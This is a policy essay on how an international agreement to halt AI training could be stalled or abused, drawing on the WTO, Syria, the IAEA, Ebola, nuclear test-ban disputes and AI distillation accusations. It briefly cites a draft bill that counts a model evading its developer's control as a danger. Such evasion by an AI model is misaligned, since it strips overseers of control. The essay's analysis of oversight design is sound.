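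If the mandate survives, the state can demand more evidence, and it can nearly always cite some real uncertainty. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR reports that much of the confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Those researchers wanted an answer, but a government that wanted to avoid one could use such questions to stall for a year.

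A developer can also stall a finding by requesting retests. It can say that the testers used the wrong settings, or it can update the model and say the finding describes a version nobody uses any more. One retest is reasonable, but if a single clean result cancels a finding, the developer has a reason to keep asking for retests, just as it has a reason to submit many variants of a model.

Withholding access is more effective because it also strengthens the demand for more evidence. A state can keep inspectors waiting for months and then complain that their report lacks evidence. Even a cooperative developer can create this problem. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence might help other developers move faster. METR had seen the material and reported on time,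 so this was not a stall, but a board member who had only the published version could fairly object that the evidence was missing.

Whoever controls the agenda can delay a finding by several months without anyone arguing against it. If a board meets four times a year, a chair who leaves the finding off one agenda delays it by three months. Opponents can also move to adjourn, or propose a milder text so that hesitant members have something else to support.

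As a last resort, a state can vote against the finding, but this is more conspicuous than delaying it, and the delay may already have made a vote unnecessary. Steps that don't look like obstruction individually can add up to half a year: a month for a legal opinion, two for further evidence, one for a retest and two until the next board meeting.

### Why delay can be enough

AI can change a great deal in half a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for METR that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Most of METR's tasks involve software. Over a stall of t months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6), so a six-month stall gives

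2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2.

Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. If horizons kept growing at the same rate, the best models would be able to do tasks of about 86 hours by the time a board finished debating a 27-hour model.

The growth rate seems fairly certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If that also holds for the 3.6-month estimate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.9 to 3.6 in six months. The horizons were much less certain. An error as large as the usual difference between two people's task times would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

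A state could use that second result to stall. Suppose a treaty set its threshold at a certain time horizon and a model seemed to have just reached it. The state could honestly say that the model's real horizon might be 2.3 times shorter. But at METR's rate, developers would close that gap in about 4.3 months. A longer delay would be hard to justify on these grounds, because by then the newest models would probably have crossed the threshold even by the state's lower estimate.

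Real work may be improving more slowly than METR's tasks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's had grown far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Time horizons also don't measure danger, so a threefold rise doesn't make a model three times as dangerous. These are good reasons not to treat 3.2 as an exact measure of the harm from a stall, but weaker reasons to think a stall is harmless, since a model close to a threshold needs only a little more progress to cross it.

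A stall can also outlast the training run it concerns. If the run has four months left, a six-month dispute lets the developer finish it and keep the weights, and the halt would then stop only the next run. Stalling also brings a competitive gain. In the earlier example, where a follower gains one month per quarter, a six-month dispute would cut the leader's lead by two months.

All this assumes that training continues during the dispute. If training had to pause while the board deliberated, the developer would want a quick decision, and a rival could hurt the developer by asking for one more test. Requiring a pause would therefore shift the incentive to stall from the developer to its rivals.

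### How the voting rule decides

Suppose seven members of a 20-member board, the developer's home state and its allies, will oppose any finding against the developer. The other 13 have no fixed position. The voting rule almost entirely determines whether the seven can protect the developer.

| Rule | Votes required | What the bloc of seven needs | Chance that a correct finding takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
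| Simple majority | 11 in favour | Three of the other 13 | 50% |
| Two-thirds majority | 14 in favour | Nobody else | 0% |
| Consensus | No objections | Only one of its own members | 0% |
| Reverse vote, two-thirds to overturn | 14 against | Seven of the other 13 | 99% |

The last column assumes that the finding is correct and that each of the 13 members outside the bloc has an independent 80% chance of recognising this. Under a simple majority, the bloc can't stop the finding by itself. But the finding fails if more than two of those 13 don't support it, so a correct finding passes only about half the time.

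Under a two-thirds rule, the bloc of seven blocks the finding by a single vote, because 14 members must approve and only 13 are available. Both sides would put heavy pressure on the bloc's most doubtful member. Under a consensus rule, the bloc doesn't need that member's vote, since any one of the seven can block the finding while the other six stay on good terms with everyone.

Under a reverse vote, the panel's finding stands if members can't agree. Overturning it takes 14 votes, so the bloc needs seven of the 13 uncommitted members, and the majority of that group decides the outcome. The rule also protects a developer if the panel makes an honest mistake. If the finding is false and each of the 13 has an 80% chance of recognizing this, the board overturns it 99% of the time.

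The reverse vote works badly when a rival has a bloc too. Suppose seven other members want a halt whatever the evidence. Only 13 members would then be left to overturn a finding, one short of the 14 required, so a false finding would stand even if all 13 saw that it was false. Requiring only 11 votes would fix this, but if the board had no rival bloc, the developer's allies could then defeat a correct finding about 25% of the time. The right number of votes depends on whether false or missed triggers are worse, and on how much governments trust the panel that makes the findings.

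Drafters also have to say how abstentions count. If the board needs a simple majority of votes cast, up to five of the 13 members in favor can abstain and the finding still passes by at least eight to seven. If it needs 11 of all 20 members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Governments that fear a large power will often abstain because abstaining is less risky than opposing that power, so this clause can matter as much as the choice between a simple majority and two-thirds.

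The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used a stronger reverse vote since 1995. Its members must adopt a panel's ruling unless every one of them, including the government that won, agrees to reject it. Before then, the losing government could block the ruling. Once rulings became very hard to vote down, pressure moved to the judges. From 2017 the United States blocked new appointments to the appeals body, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear cases. A losing government can now block a ruling by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. An AI agreement with a reverse vote would need to stop members from leaving the assessor's seats empty.

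### Syria and the investigators' mandate

In 2017, Russia ended an investigation of chemical attacks in Syria without having to vote on its findings. The UN Security Council had created the Joint Investigative Mechanism in August 2015, with Russian and American support, to identify who was responsible. Its mandate had to be renewed, and any of the Council's five permanent members could veto a renewal.

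In October 2017 the investigators were two days from reporting on a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* records that the United States wanted to renew their mandate for a year before the report came out. Russia proposed waiting until 7 November so that members could read the report first. The Council rejected the delay by eight votes to four, with three abstentions. It then voted 11 to 2 for renewal, with two abstentions, but Russia vetoed it.

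Russia had a reasonable argument for waiting. The mandate ran until 17 November, so a two-week delay would have done the investigation little harm, and Bolivia and China also wanted more discussion. Russia's representative promised to accept clear and incontrovertible evidence of guilt. Britain replied, also reasonably, that tying the investigators' future to the content of their report would politicise their work. Assessors who know that an unwelcome finding may end their mandate have a reason to soften it.

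Russia's conduct after the report made its earlier argument less believable. The investigators blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, and Russia rejected their findings and demanded major reforms. Sanders-Zakre's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* reports that on 16 November Russia vetoed an American proposal to renew the mandate, which again had 11 votes, while a rival text backed by Russia received four of the nine votes it needed. The next day Japan proposed extending the mandate by 30 days to allow more negotiation. Twelve members voted in favour, according to Oman Observer's *Russia again vetoes bid to renew Syria chemical attacks probe* (2017), but Russia vetoed that too and the mandate expired.

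Uruguay's representative recalled that after the investigation's late renewal in 2016, its staff could not work for six months and many experienced people left. An AI assessor would be at least as vulnerable to losing staff during a delay, because the companies it tests would be glad to hire them.

Other governments eventually got around the veto by using a different organisation. In June 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24 to let it identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Such a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and Russia has no veto there. The organisation's new team published its first findings in April 2020, nearly 29 months after the old mandate ended, and blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. Those findings were still useful as evidence about past attacks, but a finding about an AI model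 would have lost most of its value after such a delay.

The expiry date gave Russia much of its power. If the mandate had continued until the Council voted to end it, Russia would have needed nine votes and the agreement of the United States, Britain and France. A permanent mandate would make a badly run assessor hard to close, but it would prevent a single state from ending the mandate by vetoing its renewal.

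### Iran and the atomic agency's board

A finding can take years even when no government has a veto, as Iran's case before the IAEA's 35-member board shows. In November 2003 the agency reported that Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors for almost two decades. The board deplored this but did not formally find Iran in breach of its obligations, partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating a suspension of uranium enrichment. The board made the finding in September 2005, after Iran had resumed some of the suspended work, and reported Iran to the Security Council the following February. The Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006.

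That first delay was partly a bargain, since Iran suspended enrichment for much of it. Similarly, an AI assessor might reasonably postpone a finding if the developer stopped training during the talks.

The next dispute lasted longer and yielded much less. The agency's inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites began in 2018, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. The board passed five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 telling Iran to cooperate. It finally found a breach on 12 June 2025, accusing Iran of "sanitizing locations" and of repeatedly failing to explain the traces credibly (IAEA, 2025).

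| Date | Board's decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Finds Iran non-compliant | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2024 | Censures Iran for failing to cooperate | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| June 2025 | Finds Iran non-compliant | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Tells Iran to comply fully | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Tells Iran to declare its remaining uranium | 21 | 3 | 10 |
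| September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The 2025 finding passed easily because the board counts only votes for and against. The result was 19 to 3 (UN Geneva, 2025), so 86% of the votes cast were in favour. If the rule had required two-thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, every resolution in the table except that of February 2006 would have failed. Three opponents and a dozen abstainers would have been enough to protect Iran for two decades.

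The finding had little effect. The board had to pass a separate resolution to report Iran to the Security Council, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, and did not do so until 9 September 2026, 15 months after the finding. Even then, new sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Older UN sanctions had already returned in 2025, but through an automatic procedure that neither country could veto. During a 15-month delay like this one, AI time horizons would grow about eighteenfold at METR's rate.

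Iran also made the inspectors' work harder after each vote. Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reported that Iran answered the June 2025 finding by announcing another enrichment facility "in a secure location". After the November resolution, Iran cancelled an arrangement to resume inspections at sites that Israel and the United States had bombed, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. An assessor that expects to lose access after every finding has a strong reason to make fewer findings.

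Iran blames its attackers for much of the later delay. Israel attacked the day after the 2025 finding, and Iran's ambassador Reza Najafi argued in 2026 that continuing military operations made safe inspections impossible. His argument is a serious one for the period since June 2025, but it can't explain the seven years before. Iran's nuclear programme grew after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018 and Iran stopped observing its limits. Slow voting didn't cause that growth, but while the board was asking for explanations, Iran built up 972 pounds of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

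### Ebola and the emergency nobody wanted to declare

In 2014, officials at the World Health Organization (WHO) held back from declaring Ebola an international emergency without any government having to block the declaration. The director-general, Margaret Chan, had the authority to declare one after advice from an emergency committee. CIDRAP reported that senior officials in WHO's African office proposed stronger action in June. Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, when about 1,000 people had died.

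*Emails*, an Associated Press investigation (Cheng and Satter, 2015), found that WHO staff had raised the possibility of declaring an Ebola emergency two months before the organization did so. Officials worried that a declaration might anger the African countries involved, damage their economies or interfere with the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, according to CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) later called the delays "significant and unjustifiable". The panel also said officials had hoped "good diplomacy" would manage the crisis, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Report slams WHO for slow Ebola response*.

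The outbreak killed more than 11,000 people. Nobody can say how many would have lived if Chan had declared an emergency in June, since a declaration does not itself supply doctors or hospital beds. The officials' fears had some basis. The panel criticised countries for restricting travel more than the WHO had advised, which hurt the affected countries politically and economically.

An AI assessor would face the same temptation to delay, on a larger scale. Its staff would know that a finding could reduce a company's value by billions and start a dispute between the United States and China, while another month of study would upset hardly anyone. Changing the voting rule would not help, because a stalled finding would never reach a vote. The assessor needs a deadline for publishing an answer, even if the answer is that the evidence remains unclear.

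### A court as the place of delay

A draft American law would move the final decision from a board to a judge. In October 2026 Politico obtained the confidential AI safety bill, which Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The government would have to persuade a judge in Washington, D.C., according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

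The bill covers release and use, so it would not halt training. Its damage figure is not especially high compared with Karnofsky's tripwires, which start at $10 billion. The requirement that a risk be "imminent" is harder to meet. A model may be able to help someone build a weapon long before anybody tries, and a developer could argue that the risk is not imminent without a known attacker. By the time the government could identify one, it might be too late for a hearing.

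A court's burden of proof could prevent a justified halt. In the first section's example, stopping a model made sense for the world once the probability of danger passed about 9%. If a judge required proof that danger was more likely than not, the government would lose every case where the probability was between 9% and 50%. A developer could also delay the government by challenging the evidence and then appealing.

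The bill would require independent evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. A developer could therefore try to delay the report by slowing the assessment, for example by answering the evaluators' questions late. The bill would also let developers pay the evaluators, provided that payment did not depend on the results.

AI safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's leaked bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). They thought it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress and argued that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to rewrite a part that would override some state laws, calling its wording "not precise enough". A company spokesperson described the proposals as sensible policies that Anthropic had been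 advocating since June.

There is a case for involving a judge, because a president could block a model to punish a company or help its competitor, and a court would make the government show its evidence. American judges can also issue temporary orders within days when they think the harm is urgent. The bill would be much better protected against stalling if it required judges to consider a model's demonstrated abilities and did not make the government wait for signs of an attack.

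### The defence of vetoes

Powerful states may refuse to join an agreement that can stop their AI training without their consent. In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both insisted on a veto in the Security Council. When smaller countries objected at the founding conference in San Francisco, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft charter to show them that defeating the veto would leave them without a charter. The Baruch Plan, which would have removed the veto for atomic violations, failed in 1946.

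A halt that excluded the United States or China would achieve little, so the argument for giving them a veto is strong. A veto may also formalize what would happen anyway. If 14 governments voted to stop a Chinese training run and Beijing refused to comply, the run would continue. Some diplomats might prefer a veto to a ruling that a great power openly ignores.

A state can hold a veto over penalties against it without being able to suppress the facts. Russia and China could protect Iran from new sanctions but could not stop the IAEA's board from finding a breach, and any government could then act on that finding alone. In Syria, by contrast, Russia's vetoes ended the investigation itself, so the investigators could make no further findings after the Khan Shaykhun report. An AI agreement could let the United States and China veto penalties but not the publication of a panel's findings. Giving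 up some enforcement in this way seems a reasonable concession in return for their membership.

Delay can also correct mistakes. In early 2003 the UN's chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, asked for some more months to continue inspections in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded instead, and searchers later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. An AI panel working with immature tests will sometimes be wrong too, and a developer should have a chance to show that a finding is mistaken.

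How long to wait depends on how likely the finding is to be wrong. Suppose that a false trigger would cost $10 billion, that a finding has a 20% chance of being false, and that a month of retesting would expose four in five false findings without overturning any correct ones. The retest would save $1.6 billion on average. But if the model is dangerous, each month of waiting carries some risk of a $100 billion catastrophe. The retest is worthwhile if that monthly risk is below 2%.

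If the retest confirms the finding, the chance that it is false falls to about 5%. A second retest of the same quality would save only about $0.4 billion on average, so it is worth the wait only if the monthly risk is below 0.4%. Two retests by the same method would probably miss some of the same errors, so the second would be worth even less. On these invented figures, a developer could justify one prompt retest but would struggle to justify a series.

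A state that asks for more time can make its request more credible by saying beforehand what result it would accept. Russia came close to doing this in October 2017 when it asked for "incontrovertible" evidence, but a government can always claim that evidence falls short of that standard. A developer that names the test, the passing score and the date makes it much harder for itself to stall later, so one that refuses to name them is probably more interested in delaying the decision than in learning the result.

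## False or exaggerated allegations against a rival

A state that wants its rival to stop training may accuse it of having or hiding a model over the threshold. The accusation can benefit the accuser even if the assessor dismisses it and no halt follows.

### What an accuser gains

The accused may have to let inspectors into its data centres to disprove the charge. If some of those inspectors report to the accuser's government, they can learn how the accused builds its models. Answering the charge in public also gives competitors useful information, because the obvious way to show that a model is harmless is to release its test results or explain how engineers trained it. Inspections also take time. If the accused is in the lead and inspections delay its largest training run by a month, a follower six months behind closes up to a sixth of the gap.

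An accusation can also help a government at home. If officials say a rival is secretly training a dangerous model, they can more easily justify a large programme of their own, or leave the agreement and blame the rival. A true accusation can serve the same purposes. The United States said in 2014 that Russia had tested a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and its NATO allies eventually agreed. But when the United States left the treaty in 2019, its officials also wanted to be free to match China's missiles.

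A government may knowingly make a false allegation against a rival, though penalties may deter it. It can also mislead without lying, for example by publishing a suspicious satellite image and leaving out the engineer's report that explains it. Only someone who sees the rest of the evidence can expose the omission. A government may also sincerely believe a false allegation that suits it, because officials are seldom quick to check a method that keeps producing the results they want. Someone has to test the method to find that kind of error.

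### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The closest precedent for a disputed AI threshold is the American accusation that Soviet nuclear tests exceeded an agreed limit. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, recount that the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Both countries observed the limit from 1976, although the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990. From 1981 to 1990, the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

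Stations around the world could easily detect explosions of this size, but measuring them was harder. Seismologists recorded the first waves to arrive from a test, worked out their magnitude M, and converted it into a yield of q kilotons with a formula based on explosions of known size:

M = A + B log q.

American scientists had taken A and B from their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much more of the waves' energy than the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. If the signal is stronger by d units of magnitude, the Nevada formula overstates the yield by a factor of 10^(d/B).

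American scientists had known about this problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual figure.

When the treaty took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began to report Soviet yields well over the limit. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction for the Soviet site. It recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure it would not underestimate a Soviet test.

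Applying only half the correction can still leave a large overestimate. Suppose the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for a legal test of 150. The full correction divides the estimate by two. Because magnitude is a logarithmic scale, half the correction divides the estimate only by the square root of two, and the legal test still appears to be about 212 kilotons.

The panel had good reason to be cautious, since missing a violation might have been dangerous. But officials then treated a number chosen to avoid missing violations as the best estimate, and used it to accuse the Soviet Union. The same mistake could easily happen with AI evaluations. Evaluators can sensibly add a margin to a model's score in case testing failed to bring out its full ability, but a government shouldn't cite the adjusted score as proof that a rival has crossed a threshold.

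### How officials used the uncertainty

Even a perfect correction would have left some random error. The government told Congress that its estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If a country tests exactly at the 150-kiloton limit, half of the measurements will exceed it, and about a quarter will exceed 190 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine report that a few Soviet tests still looked too large after the best available correction, but no more so than chance would explain.

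Defence officials presented this uncertainty as an opportunity to cheat. They told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and a country trying to cheat could not control the error. When asked in 1988 to explain the charge, the head of the arms control agency replied that the United States called violations likely because it could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. By that standard, an AI developer could be judged a likely violator simply because no test was good enough to show that it had complied.

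Better measurements were available. Combining three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, would have reduced the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. The treaty also provided for the two countries to exchange the yields of past tests, but only after they ratified it, so the exchange did not happen until June 1988. In 1987 members of Congress proposed placing 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government seemed willing. The White House refused, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

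Van der Vink and Paine think that officials wanted the dispute to continue because it delayed a complete ban on testing, which the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed. They quote Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon, describing colleagues who saw wasting time on irrelevant monitoring methods as a way to stave off a ban. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, goes further, arguing that the charges were known to be false from the start, since the proper methods had been in the scientific literature for years. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blame the charges on a failure to allow for geology.

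Some of the accusers probably believed the charge. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* noted that most of the suspiciously large tests came from one site, and treated the 1977 correction as a way to avoid confronting Moscow. That suspicion was reasonable in principle, because a government can manipulate a correction as easily as an accusation. Van der Vink and Paine weren't neutral either. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet site. But the official reviews support their account of the science, and the government's refusal of data that might have settled the matter is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

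### What joint measurements changed

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each invited the other's scientists to measure one of its tests. The Americans favoured placing a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. At the Nevada test, the American c
able measurements reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while Soviet seismologists measured 140 from far away. American officials insisted the test was legal. They were probably right, since the cable method was only accurate to within about 30%, but they had never given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt.

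A Soviet journal then published the yields of many past tests in 1989, and for the four that a Norwegian station had also recorded, all the seismic measurements matched to within 30%. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling violations "likely" and wrote instead that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the joint experiments led to ratification that December. The end of the Cold War must have helped too.

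Governments could make the same kind of mistake with AI. Suppose American evaluators work out what a test score means in practice by studying American models. If a Chinese developer has trained its models heavily on similar questions, those models may score high without the matching practical ability, and the Americans would overestimate the danger. They could also underestimate it if they prompt a Chinese model badly. Each side could reduce both errors by running its tests on a few of the other's models whose practical abilities the two sides have measured together, preferably before either accuses the other.

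### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

The American and British case against Iraq combined a fabricated story, selective use of evidence and honest mistakes. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, repeated it to the UN Security Council in February 2003. American officials also said Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, though experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Iraq had deceived inspectors before 1991, so many analysts sincerely believed it was hiding weapons.

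Inspectors refuted one of the claims before the war. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that documents supposedly showing Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forgeries. This finding did not stop two governments that had almost made up their minds, and the invasion began about two weeks later. A British inquiry concluded in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify.

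The case also shows why an ally's support for an accusation may add little evidence. Britain and the United States shared much of their intelligence, and Curveball had told his story to German officials, who passed it on. An assessor that hears the same accusation from three governments should ask whether they all got it from one person.

### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

The American charge against China in 2026 is harder to judge. On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had hidden its explosions by "decoupling", or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, notes that DiNanno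 had just referred to President Trump's plan to resume American testing. China called the charge baseless and a pretext for resuming those tests.

The CTBTO, which runs the monitoring network for the global test ban, first said it had detected no event consistent with a test that day, according to KION. Chinese diplomats cited this as a refutation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). American officials then gave an exact time, and the CTBTO (2026) confirmed on 17 February that it had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the roughly 500 tonnes at which its network can identify a nuclear test, so it could not tell what had caused them.

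These measurements don't prove either government's position. The network could easily miss a muffled test. Liang cites a scientific review that found decoupling in rock reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-ton explosion would look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. But small tremors are common in the region. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), Kitov used a more sensitive method to search a large area around the test site and found 30 events in three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Most happened during working hours, which suggests mining and other industry. The Norwegian foundation NORSAR also found a signal at the stated time, with some features of an explosion, but said that an earthquake could produce the same pattern and that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. No other government had confirmed the allegation by mid-February,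 according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

Inspectors might have learned more, but the test-ban treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and nine countries still have to ratify it, including the United States and China. The accusation also came more than five and a half years after the alleged test. Inspectors would look for radioactive gases such as argon-37, which has a half-life of 35 days, so almost none would be left by then.

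The dispute has at least led to some practical work. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reported that the United States set off conventional explosives underground in September to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) described October talks between the two countries about visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, which China had first suggested. Such visits could make future accusations easier to check, though they may do little to settle what happened in 2020.

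### Accusations against Chinese AI developers

American companies and agencies have mostly accused Chinese AI developers of copying, not of crossing a danger threshold. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to distill into their own models. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the claim. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and others in a memo to Congress the same month, according to testimony by Mahmood.

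The accusations grew over the year. In April the White House described "industrial-scale" copying by groups based mainly in China, and the Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, WDEZ reported.

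On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies published a joint advisory that was more detailed than the earlier charges. It listed which American models each of six Chinese companies had targeted and how they had disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry urged Washington to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears". Four of the companies did not immediately respond. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use.

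The American companies' evidence is better than an anonymous accusation because it includes numbers, names and methods that the accused could dispute. But the American companies hold the account records, so outsiders can't easily check who was behind the accounts. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could reach that number, so the case depends on patterns across many accounts. The Chinese replies are also weak, because saying that everyone uses distillation doesn't answer the charge that the accused companies used fraudulent accounts to do it.

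Anthropic clearly has a competitive interest in its complaint. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the complaint an attempt to "kick away the ladder" in an interview with Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The American advisory also came about two weeks before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, though the timing doesn't show whether the advisory was accurate.

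A government could use the charge that a rival copied a model to claim that the rival's model is dangerous. Chen and Zhang report a letter in which Anthropic argued that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, a Claude model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking skills. In a dispute over a halt, the United States might say that if American assessors find a model dangerous, a Chinese model trained on its answers must be dangerous too. That wouldn't follow, because a copy can learn some abilities much better than others, so the assessor would need to test the copy itself.

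The evidence for accusations of chip smuggling varies in strength. In June 2025, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls. The official released no evidence, and Nvidia said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired chips. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling scheme involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. The guilty pleas are strong evidence of smuggling, but they don't show which laboratory used the chips or what it trained on them.

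### Why most allegations may be false

Even a fairly careful accuser will usually be wrong if real crossings are rare. Suppose that 5% of a rival's models have crossed the threshold. The accuser alleges a crossing 90% of the time when there has been one and 20% of the time when there hasn't. Among 1,000 models, 50 have crossed, and the accuser names 45 of them. It also names 190 of the 950 others. Only 45 of its 235 allegations are right, so the probability that any one of them is right is

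(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 19%.

The result depends mostly on how often the accuser names models that have not crossed.

| Share of other models that the accuser names | Chance that an allegation is right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 5% |

In the first section's example, a halt made sense for the world once the probability of danger passed about 9%. A 19% chance that an allegation is right exceeds that level, but a rival that could get a halt just by making an allegation would make more of them. Once it accused about 47% of the models that had not crossed the threshold, the chance that an allegation was right would fall below 9%, and the assessor should ignore its allegations, like the extreme rival's alarms.

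An allegation is much more useful as a reason to test. If the assessor tests only the 235 models that the accuser names, it avoids more than three quarters of the work and still examines 45 of the 50 dangerous ones. A test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones will flag about 41 of those 45 and 19 of the 190 safe ones. A flagged model then has about a 68% chance of being dangerous. The assessor would still miss the five dangerous models that the accuser never named.

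### Votes on inspections

Two treaties have rules meant to block abusive requests for inspections while allowing justified ones. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, if it enters into force, will require its council to approve each inspection.

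| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Vote | 31 votes stop an inspection | 30 votes start one |
| What the accuser needs | 11 members who don't vote to stop it | 30 members who vote for it |
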